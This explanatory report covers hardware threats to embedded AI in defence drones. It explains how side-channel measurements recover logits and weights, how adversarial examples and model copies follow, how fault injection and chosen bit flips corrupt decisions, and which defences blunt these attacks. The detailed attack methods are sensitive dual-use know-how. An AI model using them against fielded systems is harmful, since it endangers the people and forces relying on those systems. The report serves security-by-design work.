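# Security by design for AI in defence and other safety-critical systems: evaluating hardware threats from the first design stage

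## Why does the hardware that runs an AI system need a threat assessment?

Embedded AI is a trained model that runs on a device's own chip, without a remote server. A drone can use it to recognise vehicles on the ground, a car to detect obstacles, and a fighter aircraft to assist its pilot. Many such devices are critical systems. Thales, a French maker of defence, aerospace and security equipment, uses that term for systems whose failure can injure or kill people, destroy property or harm the environment.

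An attacker can bypass such a model's software and target the hardware that runs it, where the model exists physically as charges in memory cells and currents in a processor. Somebody who holds the device can read, measure or disturb these charges and currents, and somebody in the supply chain can alter the chip before the device is assembled. Threat modelling is the work of producing a hardware threat model, a structured account of what in the hardware needs protection, who might attack it, by which paths and with what effect.

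Designers accept the exposure because running the AI on a remote server is often worse. A drone that sends its video to a server and waits for an answer stops working when an opponent jams the radio link. Thales also gives shorter delays, lower energy use and less data to transmit as reasons for moving AI from the cloud onto the device.

### From image to decision

A small reconnaissance drone may carry an on-board neural network that recognises vehicles. The camera delivers an image as a grid of numbers, which pass through successive layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a non-linear function to the sum. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels on a large set of example images. The weights normally stay fixed in flight.

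The last layer produces a raw score for each possible answer. Engineers call these scores logits. A function named softmax then commonly turns them into probabilities, as Coqueret and Sentieys (2023), in *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence*, explain:

$$s(Z_i) = \frac{e^{Z_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j}}$$

Here $Z_i$ is the logit for answer $i$, and the sum runs over all possible answers. Suppose the drone's network gives "truck" a logit of 4, "car" 2 and "no vehicle" 1. Softmax turns these into about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the drone reports a truck. If a change in the image or an error in the arithmetic pushes the truck logit below 2, the drone reports a car.

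A microcontroller is a small chip that combines a processor with its own memory. According to *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026), flash memory holds the model's weights, the description of its layers and the code that executes them, while working memory, or SRAM, holds the intermediate values of the calculation. *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025) describes the same division. The processor fetches weights and intermediate values, multiplies and adds, and writes the results back.

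Flash memory keeps its contents without power, so a drone with a dead battery still contains the whole model. SRAM loses its contents when the power goes off, and the logits exist only while the network is running, so an attacker who wants them needs a working device and some way of observing it. A developer can program the drone to report only the winning answer, but the chip still computes the logits.

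Larger networks need larger hardware. The Jetson Orin modules from the American chipmaker Nvidia are small computers for robots and cameras. One version, the Orin NX, combines up to eight processor cores with a graphics unit and dedicated AI accelerators, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* (2026) outlines how such a module could recognise images and pass the results to a separate flight controller. Designers also shrink the network itself by quantisation, which stores its numbers at lower precision. Using 8 bits instead of 32 cuts the storage to a quarter and, as Coqueret and Sentieys note, reduces traffic to memory outside the chip. Designers usually do this to save power, but the reduced traffic also matters for security, since a connection between two chips is generally easier to tap than one inside a single chip.

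### What changes when an opponent can hold the device

A company that runs the same network on a server can keep the machine in a locked building. Outsiders reach it through a connection that the company can log, slow down or cut off. *Cybersécurité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle*, in which the French national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI) defines the field, covers attackers ranging from those who can reach a system only through a programming interface to those who have complete access down to the hardware.

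An opponent who recovers a drone has full physical access to its hardware. They can open the case, attach probes and show the network the same image ten thousand times without anyone monitoring the queries. They have no deadline, although what they learn may lose value as the drone's owner changes equipment and tactics.

Two cases from 2026 show how close this is to practice. *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) reported in September that a Swedish company's drone had picked and bombed targets using a small AI model on a commercial Nvidia module. The company, Scaleout, had described the engineering of such a system in February in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026). The drone in that paper runs a compact object detector, YOLOv8 Nano, on a Jetson Orin Nano. Each detection consists of an object class, a box around the object, a confidence value and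 a time. Other software estimates the object's position on the ground, ranks the targets, stores the last known position of any target that disappears from view and steers the drone towards it when it reappears. Recognition takes about 30 milliseconds, during which a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 60 centimetres.

Scaleout, describing its own product, wrote that the drone needed no outside computer and no operator during the pursuit. People played a larger part in the Swedish strike than this might suggest. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported that people drew the map the drone relied on, set the mission and started it, and that a pilot stood by over a continuous connection. Downing found neither a NATO order nor any use in combat. These limits change little for the hardware question, because the network that chose the target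 and its weights were both on board.

In the other case, from the war in Ukraine, the hardware was actually captured. In July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Human operators launched it towards the station, but on-board software selected the final aim point, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. Ukrainian investigators recovered Jetson Orin modules from the wreckage and from intact test drones. None of the modules used encryption, so the investigators could read the terrain images the drone used for navigation and the code listing the classes of object it was to attack. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) also reported that the object-recognition code was readable.

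The claim about encryption comes from one side in the war. The evidence for the hardware is stronger. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins, and Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* (2026) adds that Ukraine's domestic intelligence agency showed two of the damaged guidance systems to the newspaper's reporters. If the account is right, the investigators copied what was on the modules without needing a sophisticated attack. Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Tom's Hardware does not link the sheeting to the captured code, but a list of target classes would help anyone deciding what to disguise.

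Losing one drone can also expose the others. Scaleout described a system that sends updated models to single drones or entire swarms, and drones that run the same model have the same weaknesses. The files are small; Ultralytics, which develops YOLOv8, gives the size of the nano version as about 10.7 megabytes. Quick updates also help the defender, because the owner of a captured drone can send the rest of the fleet a new model. But a model fine-tuned from the old one may still resemble it, and updating the model does not replace the chip.

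### Accidents and adversaries

Engineers in aviation and other critical industries already spend much of their effort on safety, which concerns accidental failures such as a worn part, a software error, or a truck that the network misses in fog. Hardware attacks call for separate work because they are a matter of security, which concerns people who want to make the system fail or steal its secrets.

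ANSSI defines the cybersecurity of an AI system as the study of the system's vulnerabilities, and of the measures against them, with the aim of guaranteeing confidentiality, integrity and availability against an attacker. The vulnerabilities may lie in a single component, in the way the components fit together or in the system's links to a larger network. ANSSI treats wrong answers that no attacker caused as a matter of safety rather than cybersecurity, but still considers them where they could enable an attack.

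An accident and an attack can produce the same symptom. *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* warns that a network which outgrows its SRAM can fail silently. That failure is accidental, but a drone may behave in exactly the same way if an opponent deliberately disturbs its memory. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of the safety of robots, drones and other machines that use AI, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of laser-based distance sensors, in which a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can trigger the same false reading. They argue for analysing safety and security together because an accident and an attack can end in the same collision.

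Accidents and attacks may have similar consequences, but their likelihood has to be assessed differently. Safety engineers can estimate how often a part fails and add a spare, while an attacker looks for a rare failure and repeats it at the worst moment. If tests find that the network misreads one truck in ten thousand, accidental misreadings should be rare. But that rate is of little use in estimating the risk from an opponent who has a captured copy and can search for that one truck.

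### Three kinds of loss

ANSSI's three properties correspond to three things that the owner of the reconnaissance drone stands to lose.

The theft of a model is a loss of confidentiality. Training a network takes data and computing time, which makes the weights valuable to a competitor. For an armed force, the greater harm may be that the thief learns which vehicles the model can recognise and which it misses. The architecture may already be public, as with YOLOv8, which anyone can download. The owner needs to protect whatever it added through further training, as well as data stored on the drone, such as the database of detections that Scaleout's drone keeps on board.

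A manipulated decision is a loss of integrity, in which the drone keeps flying but reports something false. One way to cause this is with an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the model misreads it. Thales reported that its researchers had changed selected pixels in a picture of a tank so that image-recognition software identified it as an ambulance. Repainting a real tank to the same effect would be harder, because a camera will see it from several angles and in changing light, so the result shows a weakness in the model more than a ready battlefield method.

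Theft makes this kind of manipulation easier, because an attacker who has all the weights can calculate which small change to an image will move the logits in the desired direction. Without the weights, the attacker can train a substitute model and hope that changes that work against the substitute also work against the original. Coqueret and Sentieys point out that this approach succeeds less often or requires more visible changes. An owner who treats theft as only a commercial matter will therefore underestimate the risk.

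A disabled system is a loss of availability, as when a drone does not start or its neural network stops returning detections. Protecting against one kind of loss can cause another. A drone that erases its model's weights when it senses tampering keeps the model secret, but a false alarm in flight leaves it unable to detect objects. Whoever assesses the threats has to decide which loss matters most for the mission, and the answer may well differ between a reconnaissance drone and a pilot's assistant.

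### Why the assessment belongs at the start

Encryption would have stopped the simple copying that Ukrainian investigators described. But a drone that starts up on its own must be able to decrypt its own model, so the key is usually somewhere on board. An opponent with time and equipment can try to extract the key from the chip.

A side-channel attack infers secrets, such as a key or the weights, from physical signals like power use, electromagnetic emissions or timing. Fault injection deliberately disturbs a chip, for instance with a brief drop in supply voltage or a strong electromagnetic pulse, so that it computes or stores something wrong. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a circuit during design or manufacture, and it can stay inactive until triggered. Feng and colleagues warn that backdoors of this general kind could disable a whole fleet at once.

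The argument for dealing with such threats early goes back to November 2023, when Thales issued *Physical hacking*, a press release about a security conference in Copenhagen. Thales wrote that the growing use of AI in drones, vehicles and fighter aircraft made it necessary to consider security "from the earliest design stage", both to protect the intellectual property inside these systems and for national security. The statement was prompted by the experiment in which Coqueret and Sentieys recovered a network's logits from a chip's electromagnetic emissions.

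Thales has a commercial interest in its warning being believed. It sells defence systems that contain AI, and it runs an accredited laboratory that evaluates the security of such products and offers remedies for the weaknesses it finds. It advertised those services in the same press release as the warning. The warning may still be correct, and the researchers published their method for others to examine. But the commercial interest is a reason to judge the size of the risk by experiments and recovered hardware, and to give little weight to the company's sense of urgency. The release cited no case of anyone using a side channel against a weapon in service.

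The statement's point about timing has a practical basis that does not depend on Thales. Security by design means treating attack as a design requirement from the outset, alongside weight, power and range. Feng and colleagues find that makers of AI-driven machines still tend to put accuracy and cost first and add security as an afterthought. Software can often be repaired late, but the choice of chip largely settles whether a drone can store a key safely or detect a disturbed power supply, and how well its designers can close the debug port. Engineers use this port to connect to the processor, and leaving it open can let anyone with the right cable halt the processor and read its memory. Once a few hundred drones are in service, their owner can send them a better neural network overnight, but would have to open every drone to add a missing circuit.

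## What can an attacker learn by measuring the chip?

An opponent who recovers the reconnaissance drone can learn much about its neural network without reading the memory. The chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions depend on the numbers it is processing, so an attacker can measure these signals and infer the numbers, which is called a side-channel attack. Published experiments have recovered a network's logits, its weights and even the camera image it was processing.

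### Why computation leaks

A processor holds each bit of a number as a high or low voltage. Changing a bit moves a small charge, and this current produces a brief electromagnetic field. When a storage cell goes from 7 (00000111 in binary) to 8 (00001000), four bits flip. Going from 8 to 9 (00001001) flips only one bit, so it tends to draw slightly less current.

Engineers call the number of flipped bits the Hamming distance, and the number of ones in a value its Hamming weight. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) uses both to model what a chip leaks. A trace is a recording of the signal during one run. A single trace is usually too noisy to reveal much, because the rest of the chip is working at the same time, so attackers collect many.

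A neuron multiplies inputs by weights and keeps a running sum:

$$z_{i+1} = w_i x_i + z_i$$

An attacker who chooses the image knows the input $x_i$. They can try every possible value of the weight $w_i$, calculate how many bits of the running sum would flip for each image, and compare these predictions with the traces. The correct value's predictions usually correlate best with the traces. This method, called correlation power analysis, is powerful because the attacker can recover the weights one at a time. A weight stored in 8 bits has 256 possible values, so a thousand weights require 256,000 guesses instead of $256^{1000}$. Cryptographers have used similar methods since the 1990s to extract keys from smart cards.

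### Learning the leakage on a copy

The attacker can do better with a second device of the same model that they fully control. In a profiled attack, they first run this device on data they know and record the signal each secret value produces. Then they measure the target and look for the recorded signal that matches most closely.

Suppose the secret is one logit, stored in 8 bits. After the profiling phase, the attacker can estimate how probable any given trace would be if the logit were 40, or 41, or any other value. They measure the target $N$ times on the same image and choose the value that makes the whole set of traces most probable:

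$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \Pr[\mathbf{x}_i \mid y]$$

This is the maximum-likelihood rule, where $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the $i$-th trace and $y$ runs over the possible values. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, but it avoids computing with extremely small numbers. Weak evidence is enough because it accumulates across traces. If each trace is on average only 1.2 times as probable under 41 as under 40, twenty traces favour 41 by a factor of about 38.

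The attacker still has to estimate the probabilities. The traditional way is a template attack, which assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and stores, for each value, an average trace and a measure of its variation. The attacker can instead train their own neural network to infer the value from the trace, without assuming a particular shape for the noise.

### Reading the logits of a digit classifier

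Coqueret and Sentieys, with two colleagues at Thales's security laboratory, tested this approach on a Cortex-M7, a common type of microcontroller. The chip ran a network that sorted images of handwritten digits into ten classes. The network's weights and intermediate values were 8-bit numbers. NNOM, an open-source framework, had converted the trained model into code for the chip.

The attack targeted the softmax function, which turns the logits into probabilities. NNOM's version first finds the largest logit by loading each one from memory in turn and comparing it with the largest so far, and each load leaks information. Since most classifiers end with a softmax, the attacker does not need to know how many layers the network has or how they connect.

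Trained networks were difficult to profile because they tend to produce one high logit and many low ones, so some values hardly ever occur and the attacker cannot learn to recognise them. The researchers solved this by changing the framework's source code on the copy so that all values occurred equally often. They recorded 1.9 million electromagnetic traces for profiling and 1,000 for the attack. They compared three ways of reading the logits, averaging the results over ten attacks.

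Template attacks recovered about 66% of the logits after 11 traces, but one of the ten logits was never recovered. Multinomial logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, recovered about 80% after 10 traces. A neural network with three hidden layers recovered all ten within 5 traces. For comparison, Coqueret and Sentieys note that a side-channel attack on a protected cryptographic system can take millions of traces.

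### From logits to a wrong answer

Logits are useful to an attacker because they can change even when the final label doesn't. In the earlier example, the drone's network gave "truck" a logit of 4 and "car" a logit of 2. If brightening one pixel lowers the truck logit to 3.9, the drone still reports a truck, so only an attacker who can read the logits can tell that the change helped.

The researchers used a published method, zeroth-order optimisation or ZOO, to turn such observations into adversarial examples. It estimates the effect of a pixel by raising and lowering its brightness slightly:

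$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial X_i} \approx \frac{f(X + h e_i) - f(X - h e_i)}{2h}$$

In this formula, $X$ is the image, $h$ is a small step and $e_i$ is the direction that changes only pixel $i$. The function $f$ measures how far the attacker's target class is behind the leading class. The attacker changes the image to reduce $f$, measures again and repeats until the network gives the wrong answer. An illustration in Thales's press release shows the classifier mistaking a 7 for a 5.

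The experiment allowed up to 10,000 iterations per adversarial example. At 5 traces per iteration, that makes 50,000 traces in the worst case. Scaleout's drone needs 30 milliseconds to recognise an image, so 50,000 runs would take 25 minutes. This estimate is probably too low, because it counts one image per iteration while the formula needs two for every pixel it tests, and because 10,000 iterations were not always enough. Still, the attack itself takes little time for someone who has a captured drone on a bench.

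Profiling would take longer, about 16 hours for 1.9 million runs at the same speed, but the attacker can do it on their own copy before capturing anything. They can also reuse the profile against other models on the same chip and framework. Sending the fleet a new neural network, which helps against a stolen model, would therefore do little against this attack.

Coqueret and Sentieys compared their method with the usual alternative, training a substitute model. The substitute had the same architecture as the target and was trained on a tenth of the training images, labelled by the target. About 57% of the adversarial examples built on the substitute also fooled the target, compared with 100% of those built from extracted logits.

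The comparison makes the side channel look somewhat better than it is. ZOO works on the target itself, so an image counts as an adversarial example only once it has fooled the target, and the 100% follows by definition. The substitute needed only 6,000 queries, and its images were less distorted on average (5.80 against 7.54 on the same scale). The researchers also did not compare their method with boundary attacks, which search for adversarial examples using only the reported label, so an opponent might not need the probe if the drone reports its labels.

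### How close this is to a fielded drone

Several conditions made the measurements easier than they would be on real equipment. The attacker needed a copy of the device and had to know which framework it ran. The researchers added a trigger to mark the start and end of the softmax in each recording, though they argue that an attacker could find the softmax by its distinctive pattern. They also compiled the code without the optimisations that a manufacturer would normally use, and those optimisations may change what leaks.

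The task was simple, since handwritten digits are among the easiest images to classify and the network had only ten logits. A drone's object detector scores many candidate boxes in every image, so the attacker would have many more values to read. The copy and the framework are the easiest conditions to meet, because commercial modules are sold openly and popular frameworks are public.

Thales described the result more broadly than the paper supports. In its press release, it said that the attack revealed the AI's "secret parameters" and needed "no prior knowledge" of the system. "Parameters" usually means weights, but the experiment recovered logits. The attacker didn't need to know the weights or the architecture, but did need to know the framework and the chip. Thales also described repeating the measurement thousands of times, but the paper reports 1.9 million profiling traces.

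### Copying the whole network

The same group went on to attack the weights in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024). They assumed an attacker who sees only the final label and has no copy of the device to learn from. Their method depends on ReLU, a function that many networks apply to each neuron's sum. ReLU leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so every neuron is either on or off.

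The attack looks for inputs at which a neuron is just about to switch. At such a point the neuron's sum is exactly zero:

$$\sum_i w_i X_i + b = 0$$

where $b$ is a constant that the network learned along with the weights. Take a neuron with two inputs that switches at $(3, 0)$ and again at $(0, 6)$. Then $3w_1 + b = 0$ and $6w_2 + b = 0$, so $w_1$ must be twice $w_2$. Enough switching points give all the neuron's weights up to a common scale. The scale does not matter, because the next layer can compensate for it, but the attacker still has to work out which side of the boundary is "on".

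To find a switching point, the attacker starts with one input that turns the neuron on and one that turns it off. They test the input halfway between and keep halving the gap, which took about 40 tests per point. The attacker reads the result of each test from the side channel. The chip ran a version of ReLU that always takes the same time, a standard protection against timing attacks, but it produces 32 identical bits, all ones or all zeros depending on the sign of the sum. That difference is large enough to show up in the electromagnetic signal, and an algorithm can sort the traces into two groups without knowing which is which.

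After recovering one layer, the attacker can calculate the next layer's inputs and repeat the procedure. The last layer has no ReLU, so the researchers trained a replacement from the labels.

They measured success by fidelity, the share of test images on which the copy and the original give the same answer. The copy of a fully connected network with 1.7 million weights reached 93.2%, and the copy of a shortened MobileNetv1, a design for small devices, reached 88.4%. A copy of MobileNetv1 trained on the same queries and their labels, without any measurements, reached only 21.1%. Most of the remaining error in the measurement-based copies came from the last layer, and fidelity rose to 99.56% when the true last layer was used. Between 90% and 99% of the adversarial examples built on these two copies fooled the originals.

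Both fidelity figures assume that a single trace always shows correctly whether a neuron is on. In the measurements, a single trace was correct 85.9% of the time. Finding a switching point takes about 40 correct readings in a row, so only about 0.2% of the points would be correct. A majority vote over 13 traces raised the accuracy to 99.9%, which makes about 96% of the points correct.

This has a large effect on how long the attack takes. The network with 1.7 million weights took about 67 million queries, or nearly 900 million traces at 13 per query. At 30 milliseconds per trace, the measurements would last about ten months. The shortened MobileNetv1 would take less than two days, but it has only 5,234 weights. Coqueret and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, which is realistic for a drone whose network started from a public design such as YOLOv8.

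### Deeper networks and larger chips

Qaiss and colleagues tested the older method, correlation power analysis, under ideal conditions. They simulated an attacker who reads the Hamming weight or distance of every intermediate sum without noise. Even with 150,000 traces, the attacker could not recover every weight of an eight-layer image classifier exactly. The same simulation broke the standard cipher AES with fewer than ten traces.

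One reason is rounding. The simulated networks used 16-bit floating-point numbers, which lie further apart the larger they are. Between 8 and 16 the gap is about 0.008, so adding 0.001 to a running sum of 8 leaves it at 8. Two slightly different weights can therefore produce identical sums and identical leakage. Another reason is that a classifier discards detail until only the class is left, whereas a cipher scrambles its data so that every key produces different values. The values in a classifier's deeper layers vary less from image to image, which gives the attacker less to compare.

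An attacker who only wants a copy that classifies as well as the original needs far fewer traces, but the number still rises steeply with the network's depth.

| Target in the noise-free simulation | Layers | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|
| AES cipher, full key | 1 | fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11, a standard image classifier | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18, a standard image classifier | 21 | more than 200,000 |

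A little noise could multiply these numbers by a hundred, and with realistic noise the first layer alone took more than ten million traces. However, trained weights were easier to recover than the random ones often used in earlier experiments, and natural photographs worked better as inputs than random pixels. The results apply specifically to correlation attacks. The divide-and-conquer method detects only whether a neuron is on, so it doesn't need to tell nearly equal weights apart by their leakage, although errors still build up from layer to layer.

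The drones in the previous section use Nvidia modules, which are harder targets than a microcontroller because they carry out many multiplications at once, and the signals from these overlap. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) describes an attack on one highly parallel accelerator that worked only for the simplest filters, those with a single input and output channel. The best-known attack on an Nvidia module, BarraCUDA, recovered weights from a Jetson Nano. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, BarraCUDA took around 15 million traces recorded over ten days.

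Ten days is a short time for an intelligence service with a captured drone. But Qaiss and colleagues found no published attack that had extracted every layer of a realistic trained model from such a device. Attacks are becoming more efficient, and *Kraken* (2026) improves on earlier ones with a more accurate model of how graphics chips use energy. It also reports that when a developer adapts a public language model by changing only a small subset of the weights, an attacker has to extract only that subset. The same shortcut may work against an armed force that fine-tunes a public vehicle detector in a similar way.

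*Kraken* also reports a proof of concept in which leakage from a desktop graphics card running a language model was detectable in the far field, beyond the chip's immediate surroundings. This is still far from reading weights from a drone in flight.

Attackers can target a neural network's inputs as well as its weights and logits. *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* (Meyers, 2026) reconstructed input images and sounds from voltage fluctuations in FPGAs, chips whose circuits a designer can rewire after manufacture. The sensors were on the chip, so the attacker needed no probe. For a captured drone this adds little, because the opponent chooses the images anyway. It matters more when an untrusted component shares the chip with the neural network during a mission. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) concerns a similar risk for language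 models, the extraction of users' prompts and the models' output from edge devices. This would be a worry for an AI assistant for pilots.

### Masking and shuffling

Designers can weaken these attacks by breaking the link between the secret and the signal, or by making the signal harder to find. Masking breaks the link by splitting each secret number into random parts, called shares, so that the chip never handles the whole number. With 8-bit arithmetic, where counting starts again at 0 after 255, the chip could split a weight of 7 into 200 and 63. It picks new random shares on each run. Each share is random on its own, so measuring only one reveals nothing about the weight.

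Multiplication and addition are easy to mask because the chip can multiply the input by each share separately and add up the results. ReLU and softmax are harder because they depend on the whole value, so the chip has to combine the shares indirectly, without ever exposing their sum. An attacker can also try to combine measurements of several shares, which designers can counter by using more shares. According to *Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real et al., 2026), masking can give provable security, but its overhead grows quadratically with the number of shares. On a drone, that means slower computation, shorter battery life and a larger chip.

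Shuffling changes the order of the chip's computations without changing the numbers it processes. If a layer has 64 neurons and the chip computes them in a new random order each time, a particular neuron is computed at a given moment in only about one run in 64. The attacker's traces no longer line up, so averaging them mixes different neurons together. Coqueret and colleagues suggest masking and shuffling as defences against their own attack, which has to follow one neuron through dozens of tests, but they did not try either.

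Shuffling generally adds less overhead than masking but has no comparable proof of security. The routine that picks the random order can also leak information, so *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) proposes a hardened version of the Fisher-Yates algorithm, the standard way of shuffling a list. Coqueret and Sentieys note that attackers have also trained neural networks to overcome misaligned traces and masking.

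### Cheaper defences

Masking adds computation, so researchers have looked for protection that needs less. *MACPruning* (2025) proposed skipping some of the pixels that hardly affect the answer, such as those at the edge of an image. The chip always processes the important pixels and decides at random whether to skip each of the others. As a result, the traces no longer line up, and the attacker no longer knows which products have gone into the running sum.

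Casalino and colleagues broke this defence within a year. The patterns in the trace differ in length and shape depending on whether the chip processes an important pixel, processes an unimportant one or skips one. An attacker can recognise these patterns, cut out those for important pixels and join them into new traces that line up again.

On a small test network with the defence switched on, a standard attack recovered 3 of 25 important weights. With the traces realigned, it recovered 24 of 25 from fewer than 50,000 traces, about as well as on an unprotected chip. The researchers had to write their own version of the defence because the original code was not public, and they assumed that an attacker targeting each weight already knew the preceding ones. But they argue convincingly that better code would not repair the design. The chip never skips important pixels, so an attacker could find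 them by comparing enough runs, even if important and unimportant pixels looked identical when processed.

Commercial AI accelerators raise a different problem because their circuits are fixed. Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for running neural networks, has no instructions for choosing between two branches and performs many operations in parallel. A developer who buys it cannot add masking circuits or reorder its multiplications. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) moves the protection into training instead, which can protect devices already in use.

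One defence uses several trained versions of each layer, which have different weights but work equally well in any combination. On every run, the system picks one version of each layer at random. A network with 10 layers and 3 versions of each has $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, combinations. The attacker's traces therefore come from a mixture of different weights, and the signal varies more from run to run when the versions' weights are further apart.

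Kurian and colleagues measured the effect with a statistical leakage test common in side-channel work, which compares traces from a fixed input with traces from random inputs. A score above 4.5 indicates detectable leakage. With two versions per layer, the score for the second layer of a small digit classifier fell from 312 to 101. The first layer's score barely changed, from 155 to 152, because that layer handles the input image directly and the defence varies only the weights.

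A stronger setting, with eight versions that differed much more from one another, brought most of the second layer's scores below 4.5 and the first layer's peak score to 42. Part of this improvement comes from using 20,000 traces instead of 100,000, because the score rises with the number of traces. The test also detects leakage but does not measure how many traces an attacker would need to extract the weights. The attacker does not need every version, because one version of each layer is enough to make a working model.

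The protection made the model moderately less accurate and larger, but considerably slower. For EfficientNet, a larger image classifier, the researchers protected only the two layers that earlier attacks had targeted, using three versions of each. Accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points and the model grew by 4%, but each image took 3.2 times as long to process. The same slowdown would increase a drone's object recognition time from 30 milliseconds to about 95. At 20 metres per second, the drone would travel 1.9 metres in that time instead of 60 centimetres.

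## How can an attacker change a decision by disturbing the chip?

An attacker who disturbs a chip, rather than only measuring it, can change its calculations and make the drone's network report a car instead of a truck, or stop it from reporting anything. This is called fault injection, and cryptographers knew about it long before anyone tried it on AI. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, trace it to attacks on RSA digital signatures, in which one faulty and one correct signature were enough to forge more. According to *DeepBaR* (2024), using faults against neural networks was first proposed in 2017, and the first practical attack, which used a laser, came a year later.

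### Ways to cause a fault

A chip computes correctly only while its supply voltage stays within limits and its signals arrive on time. In voltage glitching, the attacker briefly lowers the supply voltage so that some circuits do not finish computing in time. The drop affects everything on the same supply line, so the attacker has to target a particular operation by choosing when to lower the voltage.

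An electromagnetic pulse affects a smaller area of the chip. The attacker holds a small coil just above the chip and sends a sharp pulse through the coil, which induces currents in the wiring below. A laser is the most precise of the common tools and can change single bits, as *DeepLaser* (2018) notes, but the attacker first has to open the chip's package to expose the silicon.

Other faults need no equipment. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses the same rows of a computer's main memory so often that cells in neighbouring rows lose charge and flip. This works on DRAM, the memory in PCs and larger AI modules, but not on a microcontroller's flash. *DeepBaR* also describes remote attacks that misuse a processor's own voltage and frequency controls to make it skip instructions.

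Any of these faults can change a stored weight, an intermediate value or an instruction. A wrong weight affects every image until somebody reloads the model. A wrong intermediate value usually affects only the image the chip is processing. A skipped instruction leaves out a step of the program, such as a multiplication or the check that decides whether the program may run.

### One flipped bit

Chips usually store a signed 8-bit weight in a format where the top bit counts for −128 and the others count for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The weight 5 is therefore 00000101. Flipping the top bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 4 + 1, or −123.

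Take a neuron with the inputs 2 and 3 and the weights 5 and 4. The flip changes its sum from

$$5 \cdot 2 + 4 \cdot 3 = 22 \quad \text{to} \quad -123 \cdot 2 + 4 \cdot 3 = -234$$

ReLU turns this into zero, so a neuron that should be active outputs nothing. Flipping the lowest bit instead would turn the 5 into a 4 and the sum into 20, which would probably not change the final answer.

A bit flip can change a floating-point weight much more, because some of the weight's bits store an exponent. The 32-bit format stores 0.5 as $2^{126-127}$, with 126 in the exponent field. Flipping the field's top bit turns 126 into 254, and the weight becomes $2^{127}$, or about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. The weight then almost entirely determines any sum that includes it.

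### Why chosen flips do more harm than random ones

Most bits in a network barely matter. Many are low-order bits, and large networks have weights to spare. An attacker therefore looks for the few bits that matter most. Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, write the problem as

$$\max_{W'} \sum_{i} L\big(M(x_i; W'), y_i\big) \quad \text{with} \quad HD(W', W) \le S$$

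$W$ stands for the original weights and $W'$ for the altered ones. $M(x_i; W')$ is the altered network's output for image $x_i$, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and the loss $L$ measures how wrong the output is. The Hamming distance $HD$ is the number of flipped bits, and $S$ is the maximum number of bits the attacker can flip.

The standard way to choose which bits to flip, called the Bit-Flip Attack, calculates how steeply the loss would rise with each bit. It tries flipping the bits with the steepest rise one at a time, keeps the flip that increases the loss most, and repeats. The attacker needs the model's weights or a good copy of them, which can be stolen through a side channel.

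*The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026) summarises simulations of such attacks. About 13 chosen bit flips reduced the accuracy of networks with 4- to 8-bit weights to almost zero, and a single chosen flip could reduce the accuracy of a 32-bit floating-point network by more than 90%.

Dumont and colleagues, from the French research organisation CEA and the engineering school Mines Saint-Étienne, tested this on a real microcontroller running a small digit classifier with 620 parameters of 8 bits each. Their laser could turn a 0 into a 1 at the moment the chip read a weight from flash. Doing this to the top bit of a positive weight makes it negative, changing 5 to −123, for example. The stored value stayed intact, so a later inspection of the memory would have found nothing wrong.

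The researchers used a simulation to pick the bits and then fired at them. Changing 5 of the 4,960 bits lowered the accuracy from 92% to 39%, and changing 10 lowered it to 25%. Further faults had no effect. The measurements closely matched the simulation. But the network was tiny, and the researchers acted as an evaluator who knows all the weights, has opened the package and receives a timing signal from the chip.

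An attacker can also use the same faults to infer weights. If forcing a bit to 1 changes the network's output, the bit must have been 0, and if nothing changes, it was probably 1. Dumont and colleagues recovered 91.9% of the top bits this way in a simulation on a network with 109,000 parameters. They consider this enough to train an effective substitute.

### What an unaimed pulse does

Breier and colleagues measured the opposite case, heavy damage not aimed at particular bits. They loaded parts of four image classifiers into a 4 MB memory chip, fired one electromagnetic pulse at it and ran the damaged network on a separate graphics card. They repeated this for 352 parts, with weights in two floating-point and two integer formats. On average, a pulse changed 6% to 7.5% of the bits, whatever the format.

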